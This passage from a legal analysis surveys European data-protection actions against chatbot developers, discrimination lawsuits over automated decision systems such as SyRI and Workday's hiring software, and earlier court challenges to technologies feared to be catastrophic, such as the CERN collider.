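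The judge did not need to examine OpenAI's nine other grounds. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the result a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. That seems too strong, because the judge held that the Italian case should have continued in Ireland, and the Irish regulator could still find that OpenAI broke the law. But three years after the bug, OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT ran on when the bug occurred, and nobody had ruled on whether it trained them lawfully.

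PPC Land criticises the one-stop shop for concentrating power in a single country and encouraging companies to establish themselves there. The Rome ruling strengthens that incentive because a foreign developer can change its regulator during an investigation. Italy can still punish companies without an EU base. In 2025 it fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million.

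### DeepSeek

The Italian regulator acted faster and more severely against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the two companies behind the service claimed on 30 January 2025 that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The regulator immediately prohibited them from processing Italian users' data.

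The app was no longer available in Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still use the website, which the regulator considered enough for the GDPR to apply, according to datenschutz notizen. D'Ottavio notes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* that this limit was definitive, whereas the one on ChatGPT was provisional.

OpenAI cooperated within days because it wanted Italian customers and had assets and plans in Europe. A company without such interests has less reason to cooperate. The Italian order restricted DeepSeek's service, but DeepSeek had also published its model for anyone to download, so a firm in Milan could keep running a copy on its own computers without sending data to China.

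### What makes training lawful

The GDPR prohibits the use of personal data without one of six legal bases. A developer training on the open internet can't ask millions of strangers for consent, which leaves legitimate interests as the only realistic basis.

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from training its Grok model on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September without a ruling. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for guidance.

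The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in December 2024, accepts that developers can rely on legitimate interests if they pass a three-step test. For example, a developer might rely on legitimate interests to train a chatbot on a copy of a gardening forum where a woman in Lyon described her divorce under her own name in 2011.

1. The developer needs an interest that is lawful, clearly defined and real. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify.
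2. Using the data must be necessary, so the developer has to ask whether a less intrusive method would work. It might replace real names with invented ones, which the board considers particularly suitable for language models.
3. The woman's interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's. It helps the developer that the forum was public. But she had no relationship with the company, may have forgotten the post, and could hardly have expected this use of it in 2011. A sentence in the developer's privacy policy would not by itself change what she could expect.

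If the balancing test goes against the developer, the developer can add safeguards beyond those the law already requires. The board's examples include waiting between collecting data and training so that people have time to object, accepting objections without asking for reasons, avoiding websites that reject scraping, and filtering personal data out of the model's answers. The board also warned that indiscriminate scraping can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves, a concern the CJEU raised about phone records in 2014.

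Anyone whose data a company uses on this basis also has a right to object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. To object, the woman in Lyon would have to find out that the developer had copied the forum. If she objected after training, the developer could leave her post out of its next model, but the current one would already have learned from it.

The opinion does not approve or condemn any particular model. It also does not cover sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, for which the GDPR requires an additional justification. Any developer that copies much of the internet will collect some sensitive data, and the board has noted elsewhere that people do not waive this protection just because the information is public.

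### Meta's victory in Cologne

The first important court ruling on the balancing test favoured the developer. Meta had planned to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in 2024. Schrems's group, noyb, complained in 11 countries, and Meta paused the plan that June at the Irish regulator's request. Meta then said it would start on 27 May 2025, and a German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction.

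The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive alternative. In the balancing step, it gave weight to the fact that Meta would use only public posts by adults, which search engines could also find. Meta had announced its plans, and users could object or make their posts private. Meta had also removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

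These were urgent proceedings, so the judges made only a preliminary assessment, and another court could decide differently after a full trial. The safeguards they relied on also protect account holders better than other people. A man who has never used Facebook but appears in his sister's public posts can't make them private, and may never learn that he needs to object.

The earlier pause achieved more than the lawsuit. It kept Europeans' posts out of Meta's training for almost a year, during which Meta trained and released new models using other data.

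### False statements about real people

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand correction or erasure. A bank clerk can find and correct a customer's wrong date of birth, but a language model has no such entry to change. OpenAI told the Italian regulator that its model works without a database and consists of numbers used to predict which word is likely to come next. If asked for a little-known person's birthday, the model may give a date simply because a date fits the sentence.

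In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him. In March 2025, noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man with no public role. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third, alongside correct details such as his home town. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

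OpenAI told the Italian regulator at a hearing in April 2024 how it handles requests to erase or correct information. For an erasure request, the company said it stops ChatGPT from repeating the information and keeps it out of future training. For a correction request, it tries to correct the model by further training, or else filters the answer. OpenAI also argued that text no longer contains personal data once the company has broken it into the small units used for training.

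The EDPB rejected that argument as a general rule eight months later. A model can absorb personal data into its parameters, and researchers have extracted some from existing models. The board treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it, through attacks or ordinary questions, is insignificant. A regulator has to check this for each model rather than rely on the developer's word.

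If a model is not anonymous, people can use their GDPR rights against the model itself as well as the training data. But a filter may be the only practical remedy. A reliable filter would solve most of the problem for the Norwegian, since nobody using the filtered model would see the accusation again. The filter would not help if someone ran a copy of the model without it, which is easy when the developer has published the model.

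Under the Rome court's reasoning, the Irish regulator would lead on complaints of this kind against OpenAI, even when other regulators receive them.

### Ordering a company to delete a model

The EDPB says that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of data, or order it to erase the data concerned. If it cannot erase only that data, they may order it to erase the entire dataset, the model, or both. Any such order has to be proportionate, so regulators should consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of personal data involved, the cost, and whether a milder measure such as retraining would be enough.

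The board distinguished three situations:

- The developer uses its own unlawfully trained model, which still contains personal data. Regulators decide case by case whether the original violation makes later use unlawful too.
- Another company uses the model. It should have checked whether the developer broke the law, especially if a court or regulator had already said so.
- The developer has made the model truly anonymous. The GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, so the earlier violation should not affect it.

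The last rule gives developers a good reason to remove personal data from their models, but it also lets a company train a model unlawfully, anonymise it and keep using it. The company would still risk a fine for the training.

The United States has gone further with smaller companies. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had allegedly misled users about facial recognition. The company had to delete the models it had built with their photos. Everalbum could lose those models without much effect on anyone else, but an order to delete a frontier model would disrupt millions of users and businesses. The developer would argue that filters, a fine or retraining would protect people just as well, and that argument would be strong under the proportionality test.

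Deletion would also come late, since Italy took 19 months to go from its first order to a fine. A developer that had already retired the model would lose little by deleting it, unless the order also covered newer models built using the old one. The board did not discuss that possibility.

### Europe's plans to ease AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two changes that would help developers. The first would state in the GDPR that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. The balancing test would remain, and people would get an unconditional right to object. The second would create an exception for sensitive data. A developer would have to try to keep such data out and delete any it found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, it could keep the data as long as the model did not reveal them.

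The first change would mostly confirm what the EDPB and the Cologne court already accept, though the unconditional right to object would go somewhat beyond current law. The second matters more, because the presence of stray sensitive data is one of the strongest arguments against almost any model trained on the open internet. The Parliament still has to approve the changes. If it does, claimants will have fewer arguments against training itself and more reason to focus on models' outputs about people.

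### Complying without slowing down

A developer that wants to satisfy European regulators has a fairly clear list of tasks:

- write the legitimate interests assessment, and date it, before using the data;
- publish a notice and an objection form well before training starts, as Meta did;
- skip websites that refuse scraping, and replace names in the rest;
- set up a genuine main establishment in one EU country, so as to deal mainly with one regulator;
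- filter the model's answers when someone complains about them.

Lawyers and a small team of engineers can do most of this while the rest of the company works on the next model. None of it limits how much computing power the developer uses or how capable the model becomes. The waiting period could delay training only on the newest data, and the developer can train on older data in the meantime.

A developer can also delay its launch in Europe. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months later than in most of the world, after the Irish regulator raised questions. Google's research continued during the delay.

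### Data and dangerous capabilities

European privacy law reaches further than the climate and surveillance cases did. It applies to any company that offers a service to people in the EU, even one with no office there, and a regulator can order a halt within days. But the order covers only the use of personal data, so a developer that trained a model on scientific papers with the names removed could comply fully with the GDPR even if the model helped people make biological weapons.

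The balancing test gives claimants one limited way to raise the risk of misuse. The EDPB lists threats to people's safety from malicious use among the risks that regulators may weigh, and suggests checking whether the developer has controls against deepfakes, phishing and manipulative AI agents. A claimant could therefore argue that a company has no right to use her posts to build a model that criminals could easily use against her. To succeed, she would have to persuade the regulator that the danger to her outweighed the company's interest in her data. Even then, the developer could remove Europeans' posts and train the same kind of model without them.

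## Discrimination claims against automated decisions

Discrimination law governs how an AI system's decisions affect different groups of people. A developer whose use of data complies fully with the GDPR could still face a discrimination claim if employers used its model to reject women more often than men. The leading cases concern a Dutch fraud detection system, British police cameras and American recruitment software. These systems are all much simpler than a frontier model, but judges had to decide who is legally responsible for a system that may be biased.

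### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule disadvantages people who share such a characteristic, without justification. A warehouse that refuses to hire women discriminates directly. If it hires only people taller than 180 cm, it discriminates indirectly, because the rule excludes nearly all women, unless the job requires that height. American lawyers call these two forms disparate treatment and disparate impact.

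Software can discriminate without being given anyone's race or age, because other details reveal them. A graduation year indicates a person's age, and a college or postcode may suggest their race. Usually nobody intended the result, so most claims about automated decisions are for indirect discrimination, where the claimant does not have to prove intent.

The claimant does need statistics. Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply to an insurance company, and its software passes 200 of the men and 60 of the women to a recruiter. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.6. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The software would have had to pass 80 women to reach 0.8.

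A court also has to consider chance. If only 10 men and 10 women applied, and the software passed five men and three women, the ratio would again be 0.6. But software that picked eight people at random would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. With 600 applicants, random selection would do so less than once in 100,000 tries. The ratio can also understate a disparity. Software that passes 98% of men and 90% of women has a high ratio of 0.92, but it rejects women at five times the rate of men.

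Under US law the claimant must show that there is a significant disparity and that a specific practice caused it. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In age cases the employer needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

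European law works in a similar way. Once the claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must disprove it or justify the rule. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the CJEU held that if women earn less on average and nobody can tell how the employer sets pay, the employer must prove that its system does not discriminate. A lawyer could make the same argument about software that nobody can explain. The European Court of Human Rights also accepts statistics as evidence. In a 2007 case, it relied on figures showing that about half of the Roma children in a Czech city attended special schools, against under 2% of other children. But the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of its other rights, and it contains no right to a job.

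### SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) in poorer neighbourhoods to look for fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies pooled their records on people's work, income, housing and debts, and software compared them with a risk model to decide whom officials should investigate. Seven parties sued, including a Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights.

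On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020)). It accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and, like the Strasbourg judges in *S. and Marper*, said that a state has a special responsibility when it uses new technology. But the government would not disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters could adapt to it. Neither the court nor the people the system flagged could therefore check how it worked, and the law had too few safeguards to make up for that.

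The judges saw a risk that SyRI would link fraud with poverty or a migrant background, but they did not find that it discriminated. They said they could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk, and counted this against the government when they weighed the interference with privacy. Campaigners' accounts can blur the distinction between a risk and a finding of discrimination. For example, Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* mentions a substantial risk of discrimination directly after the privacy violation.

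The secrecy would probably have defeated a separate discrimination claim, because the claimants had no selection rates to compare. But it helped their privacy claim, since the state has to justify an interference with privacy and could not justify a system it refused to explain. A claimant who suspects bias in a government's AI system may therefore do better to sue over privacy.

The ruling ended the use of SyRI, and the government did not appeal. But parliament later passed a law, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI", that lets several partnerships of public bodies pool and analyse data.

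### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police bought the facial recognition software NeoFace Watch from the Japanese company NEC. Cameras scanned faces in a crowd, the software compared them with a watchlist, and an officer checked any match before the police acted. Goulding (2021), in *Bridges v South Wales Police*, counts 70 deployments and says the cameras scanned Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, twice. She is a lawyer at Liberty, the campaign group that supported his case.

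Bridges lost in 2019, when the judges saw no particular reason to suspect the software of bias. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted three of his five grounds of appeal in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Two of them concerned privacy and data protection. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the police had not properly assessed the effect on people's data.

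The third ground was the public sector equality duty, a British rule that makes public authorities consider the need to eliminate discrimination. Parliament introduced its first version, on race, after an inquiry into how the police handled the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager. The duty concerns process rather than outcome. An authority has to consider whether a seemingly neutral policy could harm one group more than another, both before adopting it and while using it.

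Nobody proved that NeoFace was biased. NEC's witness said the company had trained it on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces, and on people from many ethnic groups. But NEC kept the details confidential, and Bridges's expert said he could not tell without them whether the system discriminated. The police had figures on 290 alerts, which showed that 82% of the alerts for women and 66% of those for men were wrong. These figures did not settle the question either, because the police had deleted the data of everyone who did not match and so did not know how many women and men the cameras had scanned.

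The Court of Appeal held that the police should have checked, themselves or through an independent party, whether the software had an unacceptable bias. NEC's confidentiality did not excuse them, and neither did having an officer check each match, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) presents the case as guidance on whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm, and in this case the judges gave that task to the government.

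South Wales Police fixed the problem without giving up the technology. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software and reported in 2023 that it found no statistically significant bias at the setting the police used, and the force resumed scanning crowds.

A British hospital or police force that wanted to use a frontier model would owe the same duty. If the developer refused to share test results or allow testing, the authority could not use the model without risking a breach of the duty, so the ruling gives public buyers a reason to demand evidence. Private companies generally do not owe the duty.

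### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that used software from the American company Workday, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

The federal statutes he relied on prohibit discrimination by an "employer", and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin reasoned as follows:

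1. Employers cannot escape liability by handing their traditional functions, such as hiring, to someone else.
2. A company that takes over such a function is the employer's agent, and can itself be liable.
3. It makes no difference whether the agent uses people or software, since otherwise employers could avoid the law by automating.
4. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software rejected some candidates and recommended others, which is a hiring function.

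Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly built its tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. Employers who did not know could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. But she said that the maker of a spreadsheet is not an agent when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet does not help decide whom to hire.

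Judge Lin let the disparate impact claims over race, age and disability go ahead. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers. At this stage a judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Lin made no finding that the software discriminates.

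In May 2025 Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed people over 40 to join the age claim. Workday objected that the group could number in the hundreds of millions. According to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, the company stated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin replied in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. The applicants shared one alleged injury, having to compete on unequal terms.

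The case then moved on in 2026:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age. She dismissed some California claims and one person's disability claim, but let the claimants rewrite them (HR Dive (2026)) |
| 22 June | She let the California claims proceed, because Workday has its headquarters there (Hoff (2026), in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). She also allowed the claim that gaps in employment act as a proxy for disability, and dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds (Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)) |
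| 14 September | The claimants asked her to certify a class action (Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)) |
| 10 November | Workday opposed the class action and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)) |

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Her ruling on age could also be reversed on appeal, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants cannot bring such claims.

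In its November filings, Workday challenges the claimants' evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that the data the claimants obtained contain no ages and that their expert gave no opinion on causation. The claimants also describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If that holds for applicants generally, the software probably did not cause the rejections. But most job applications fail, so the claimants' own experiences cannot show whether the features raised the rejection rate for one group. That would require comparing rejection rates for large numbers of applicants with and without the features.

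### From the employer to the model maker

Suppose a hospital chain in Ohio buys recruitment software from a small vendor. The software sends each CV to a frontier model, which scores it from 1 to 10, and the chain interviews only people who score 8 or more. The model gives lower scores to older nurses.

The hospital is responsible for its own hiring, whoever built the software. The vendor is in much the same position as Workday and would probably count as the hospital's agent if another judge followed Judge Lin. Her order does not bind other courts, and no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning.

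The developer could compare itself to the maker of the spreadsheet, since it sells a general tool, the vendor wrote the instructions, and perhaps neither the hospital nor the vendor told it that the model was being used to choose nurses. Its terms of use may also require a person to review such decisions. But a spreadsheet only applies a filter that someone else has chosen, whereas the model reads the CV and judges the applicant. Lin's test depends on the function the employer handed over, and scoring applicants is plainly a hiring function. The weak point in the claimant's case is whether the hospital delegated that function to the developer, since the two may have no contract with each other.

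A developer that sold its own recruitment product would lose most of this defence. OpenAI announced plans in 2025 for a platform to match workers with employers. Because such a service would find candidates, it might even count as an employment agency, which Workday did not.

The June ruling on California law could help claimants too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also based in the state, so a job applicant rejected elsewhere might argue that the developer designed and controlled the model in California. Lawmakers could settle the matter by statute, as Colorado tried to do with a law that xAI then challenged in court. The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties on the company that turns a general-purpose model into a hiring tool. That company must follow the strict rules for high-risk systems, while the model's maker mainly has to give it technical documentation.

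No ruling appears to hold a frontier developer liable for discrimination in its model's decisions. Even Workday, a much easier target for such claims, has not yet gone to trial.

### What a claimant would have to prove

An older nurse suing the developer would first need the selection rates by age, but the hospital may not have recorded applicants' ages. She would also need to know which employers used the model. In Mobley's case, the judge had to order Workday to name the customers that used its AI hiring features, according to People Matters.

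Then she would have to trace the disparity to the model. Her expert could submit thousands of CVs that are identical except for the graduation year. Lower scores for earlier years would show that the vendor's software disadvantages older applicants, but the cause might be the vendor's instructions rather than the model. The expert would have to run the same instructions on other companies' models. If they all gave older nurses lower scores, the instructions would be the more likely cause. If only one did, and it did so in several vendors' products, the evidence would point to its developer. The tests would have to use the version of the model that scored the nurse, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time she sues.

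Some claimants do not rely on statistics. According to HR Dive, job applicants in a California lawsuit accuse Eightfold AI, another recruitment company, of collecting their personal information without their knowledge and ranking them by "likelihood of success". They do not need to show that the rankings favour any group.

A discrimination ruling against a frontier developer could be expensive because hiring software handles so many applications. Dayton's BIN 1340 cites the claimants' figure of more than 356 million applications submitted through Workday's software in 2024 alone. But the developer could comply by correcting the scores or forbidding customers to use the model for hiring, and a judge would have no reason to stop it from training a more capable model.

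## Earlier lawsuits to stop technologies feared to be catastrophic

Claimants who want to stop a technology altogether have to allege a much larger danger than biased hiring scores. They have alleged such dangers from a particle accelerator, a nuclear reactor, a genetic engineering plant and a series of bomb tests. Only the opponents of the genetic engineering plant won, and their victory lasted less than eight months.

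### Black holes at CERN

CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research, runs the Large Hadron Collider under the French-Swiss border. The machine collides beams of protons at nearly the speed of light. Before it started in September 2008, some physicists had suggested that the collisions might create microscopic black holes, which most of them expected to evaporate at once. A few critics feared that one might survive and grow until it swallowed the Earth.

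A German woman living in Zurich feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might destroy the planet in less than five years. A Swiss court dismissed a claim against CERN because treaties protect the organisation from lawsuits in its host countries, according to the American law professor Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The woman also sued the German government, one of the 20 that ran CERN. She wanted it to press for a limit on the collision energy, at a level older accelerators had already reached, until experiments had refuted the warnings. Courts in Cologne and Münster refused her an urgent order in 2008. That August the European Court of Human Rights also refused to block the launch, as Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported.

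In Hawaii, a retired radiation safety officer, Walter Wagner, and a Spanish science writer, Luis Sancho, sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. Besides black holes, they feared "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. They relied on a law that makes federal agencies publish an environmental impact statement before any "major federal action". *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (Cuniberti, 2008) reports that one of the plaintiffs had aimed mainly at the American defendants and did not know whether CERN would appear in court.

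In 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. She ruled that the U.S. contribution was not a major federal action because the country had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote in CERN's council. She accepted that the debate concerned more people than physicists, but said it belonged in the political process. Even if the plaintiffs had won, the agencies would only have had to write an environmental impact statement.

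The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on a different ground, standing. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), it held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. An order in Wagner's favour would also have changed nothing, because the American agencies did not control the collider and he had never properly served the lawsuit on CERN.

### The German Constitutional Court's test

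On 18 February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to take up the German woman's complaint. It did not require her to go through a full trial first, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before a trial could finish, and if she was right she would lose her rights permanently.

The German constitution obliges the state to protect life, including against other people. The Federal Constitutional Court normally finds a breach only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short of protecting life. But the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. If a scientific project could cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" proportions, current science must practically rule it out. If experts are discussing an intelligible way for the disaster to happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state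 must take suitable precautions. If the state is taking part in the project itself, it must stop taking part.

This is a generous standard, but a claimant first has to show that there is a danger at all:

- She cannot just point to a warning and demand that the state refute it.
- She has to deal with the evidence against the warning, at the level of argument the science has reached.
- Other people must be able to test her account of how the disaster would happen.
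- The size of the disaster does not excuse her from any of this.

The woman's lawsuit failed because parts of her theory, such as an "atto-quasar", contradicted accepted physics, and by her own account nobody had published or even outlined them. The judges worried that if such claims were enough, anyone could halt any research project by saying it would cause a disaster.

The scientific consensus counted heavily against her. Most physicists thought the black holes would evaporate. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere, and that some very dense stars could not exist if such black holes could swallow them. Even the minority claimed only that nobody had disproved its scenario. The judges said that courts cannot settle a scientific dispute but can check whether the government gathered the available knowledge and assessed it responsibly.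 If it did, it may rely on established science.

She tried again, and the higher administrative court in Münster rejected her claim in October 2012. The court saw no reason to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012).

### Weighing a tiny chance of losing everything

Johnson, who wrote before the German decision, also thought a disaster very unlikely. But he argued that judges should not leave the risk assessment to people who wanted to run the experiment.

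Johnson first showed why the usual methods fail. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero, even one in a trillion, makes the result infinite. Putting a finite price on the Earth helps little, because the answer depends on guesses. The judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, assumed that an older American collider had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing it, and calculated that the collider would do $100 million more harm than good over ten years. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with similar ones and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion. At $5 million for each life, a value economists have drawn from people's wages in dangerous jobs, the risk alone would cost about $30 billion.

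The rules on expert evidence did not help either. A judge would normally ask whether anyone has tested a theory and whether scientists in the field accept it. But here the claimants were suing to prevent the test, and the scientists in the field were in effect the defendants.

Johnson's alternative was to examine the scientists and their work instead of the physics. He proposed four questions, and his answers for the collider were not flattering:

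| Question for the judge | Johnson's evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the underlying theory settled? | Physicists first argued that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes, then that the black holes would evaporate. By 2008 CERN no longer relied on either argument |
| Could the work contain mistakes? | The 2008 argument depended on observations of eight stars. Physicists assessing the older American collider had called a risk of up to 1 in 5,000 comfortable, and changed their paper after a colleague objected |
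| Could group pressure have distorted it? | Particle physicists form a small, close community, and one at CERN called the critics "nuts" |
| Do the experts have a stake in the result? | Every author of the two main safety papers had a link to CERN |

He also drew on work by three Oxford philosophers, who pointed out that an expert's estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose an expert puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has made a mistake, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if so, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times her figure.

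Judges can investigate mistakes and conflicts of interest by ordering a defendant to hand over documents and by questioning witnesses. Johnson found a precedent for acting on what they find in a 1946 appeal, in which a railway wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. A landslide onto a passing train was unlikely, but the judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

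This method can only show that a reassurance is unreliable, not that an experiment is dangerous. Scientists with a stake in a harmless experiment would also do badly on the fourth question. Johnson knew that blanket scepticism would let objectors stop any complicated research, and he did not say whether a judge should have stopped the collider. The German court would probably have answered that distrust of experts is not evidence of danger. His questions are more useful for deciding whether a judge should look further, and no judge has yet reached that stage in a collider case.

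### Kalkar and the risk that remains

The German judges took much of their reasoning from a 1978 decision about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Fast breeders are designed to produce more nuclear fuel than they use. A nearby farmer challenged the construction permit, and the administrative court in Münster doubted whether the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 was a sufficient basis for such a reactor.

The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that parliament must itself decide a question as important as whether the country uses nuclear power, and that it had done so in 1959. Parliament might have to reconsider that choice if new developments undermined it. But when a technology's consequences are uncertain, the court reasoned, elected politicians have to choose, and judges should not substitute their own assessment.

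The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took the precautions required by current science and technology. The farmer could not insist on absolute certainty of safety, because the state could then license almost no technology. Once an accident is practically impossible by the best available knowledge, the remaining uncertainty is a "residual risk" that all citizens have to bear.

The Federal Constitutional Court later distinguished the Kalkar case from the collider case. Nobody disputed that the Kalkar reactor would contain deadly radioactive material, so the only question was whether engineers could control it. In the collider case, the government denied that the collider created any danger.

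Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but it never produced electricity. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the remaining permits, and the federal government gave up the project in 1991. Politicians were able to stop the reactor because the law required a series of permits.

### The insulin plant

In the 1980s the chemical company Hoechst was building a plant in Frankfurt to make human insulin with genetically modified bacteria. Neighbours sued, and on 6 November 1989 the highest administrative court of the state of Hesse, which sits in Kassel, stopped the project in urgent proceedings. It reasoned roughly like this:

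1. The state must protect life and health against the risks of a new technology.
2. Under Kalkar, parliament itself must decide whether to accept risks that could be so far-reaching.
3. Parliament had not decided anything about genetic engineering. The only substantial rule in force, according to a Bundestag paper, was a 1988 change to an ordinance, which gave the public a say when a company applied for a permit.
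4. Until parliament expressly allowed the technology, nobody could build or run such a plant.

Hoechst had to stop building immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. The neighbours did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous.

Many German lawyers thought the ruling reversed the constitutional principle that people and companies may normally do whatever the law does not forbid, and that the state needs a statute to restrict them. The Kassel judges required a statute before a company could act. They also took away a private company's freedom by relying on a duty that binds the state. Critics added that Kalkar concerned whether an existing statute was adequate, and did not make every unregulated technology illegal.

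No higher court settled the argument, because parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act, which took effect on 1 July 1990. The act introduced safety levels and permits, and was meant both to promote the technology and to protect people from it. The government had already drafted a bill by August 1989, and European directives of April 1990 required legislation anyway, so the judges at most sped it up. Hoechst did not start regular production of genetically engineered insulin in Frankfurt until 1998. The American company Eli Lilly had sold such insulin since 1982, so the dispute delayed a German factory far more than it delayed the technology.

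Parliament later tightened the rules on genetic engineering, and the state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged them. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), allowing parliament to be cautious although science had not settled the technology's long-term effects. Scientific uncertainty thus helps governments defend a decision to regulate as well as a decision not to.

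An opponent of frontier AI could hardly repeat the Kassel argument in the EU today, because the AI Act already regulates general-purpose models and is written on the assumption that companies will make them.

### Nuclear tests in the Pacific

In June 1995 France announced that it would resume underground nuclear tests at two atolls in French Polynesia. Vaihere Bordes and John Temeharo, who lived on Tahiti, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the tests threatened their rights to life and to private and family life. They feared that radioactive material would enter the food chain and that further explosions would crack the atolls and cause a catastrophic accident.

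The Committee had said in 1984 that the testing of nuclear weapons was among the greatest threats to the right to life. It repeated this in July 1996, but declared the complaint inadmissible because the claimants had not shown that the tests had violated their rights or posed a real threat of doing so. Scientists disagreed about whether the atolls might break up, and the Committee said it could not determine who was right. France had by then carried out six tests and finished the programme.

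Bordes and Temeharo had a better scientific case than the collider's opponents, since the danger from radioactive material was well known and experts disagreed about the risk at the atolls. They lost because that disagreement left the Committee unable to find a real threat.

### When developers give the warning

Nearly all physicists thought the collider was safe, and those who had built it were among the most confident. With AI, some of the strongest warnings come from the companies building it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

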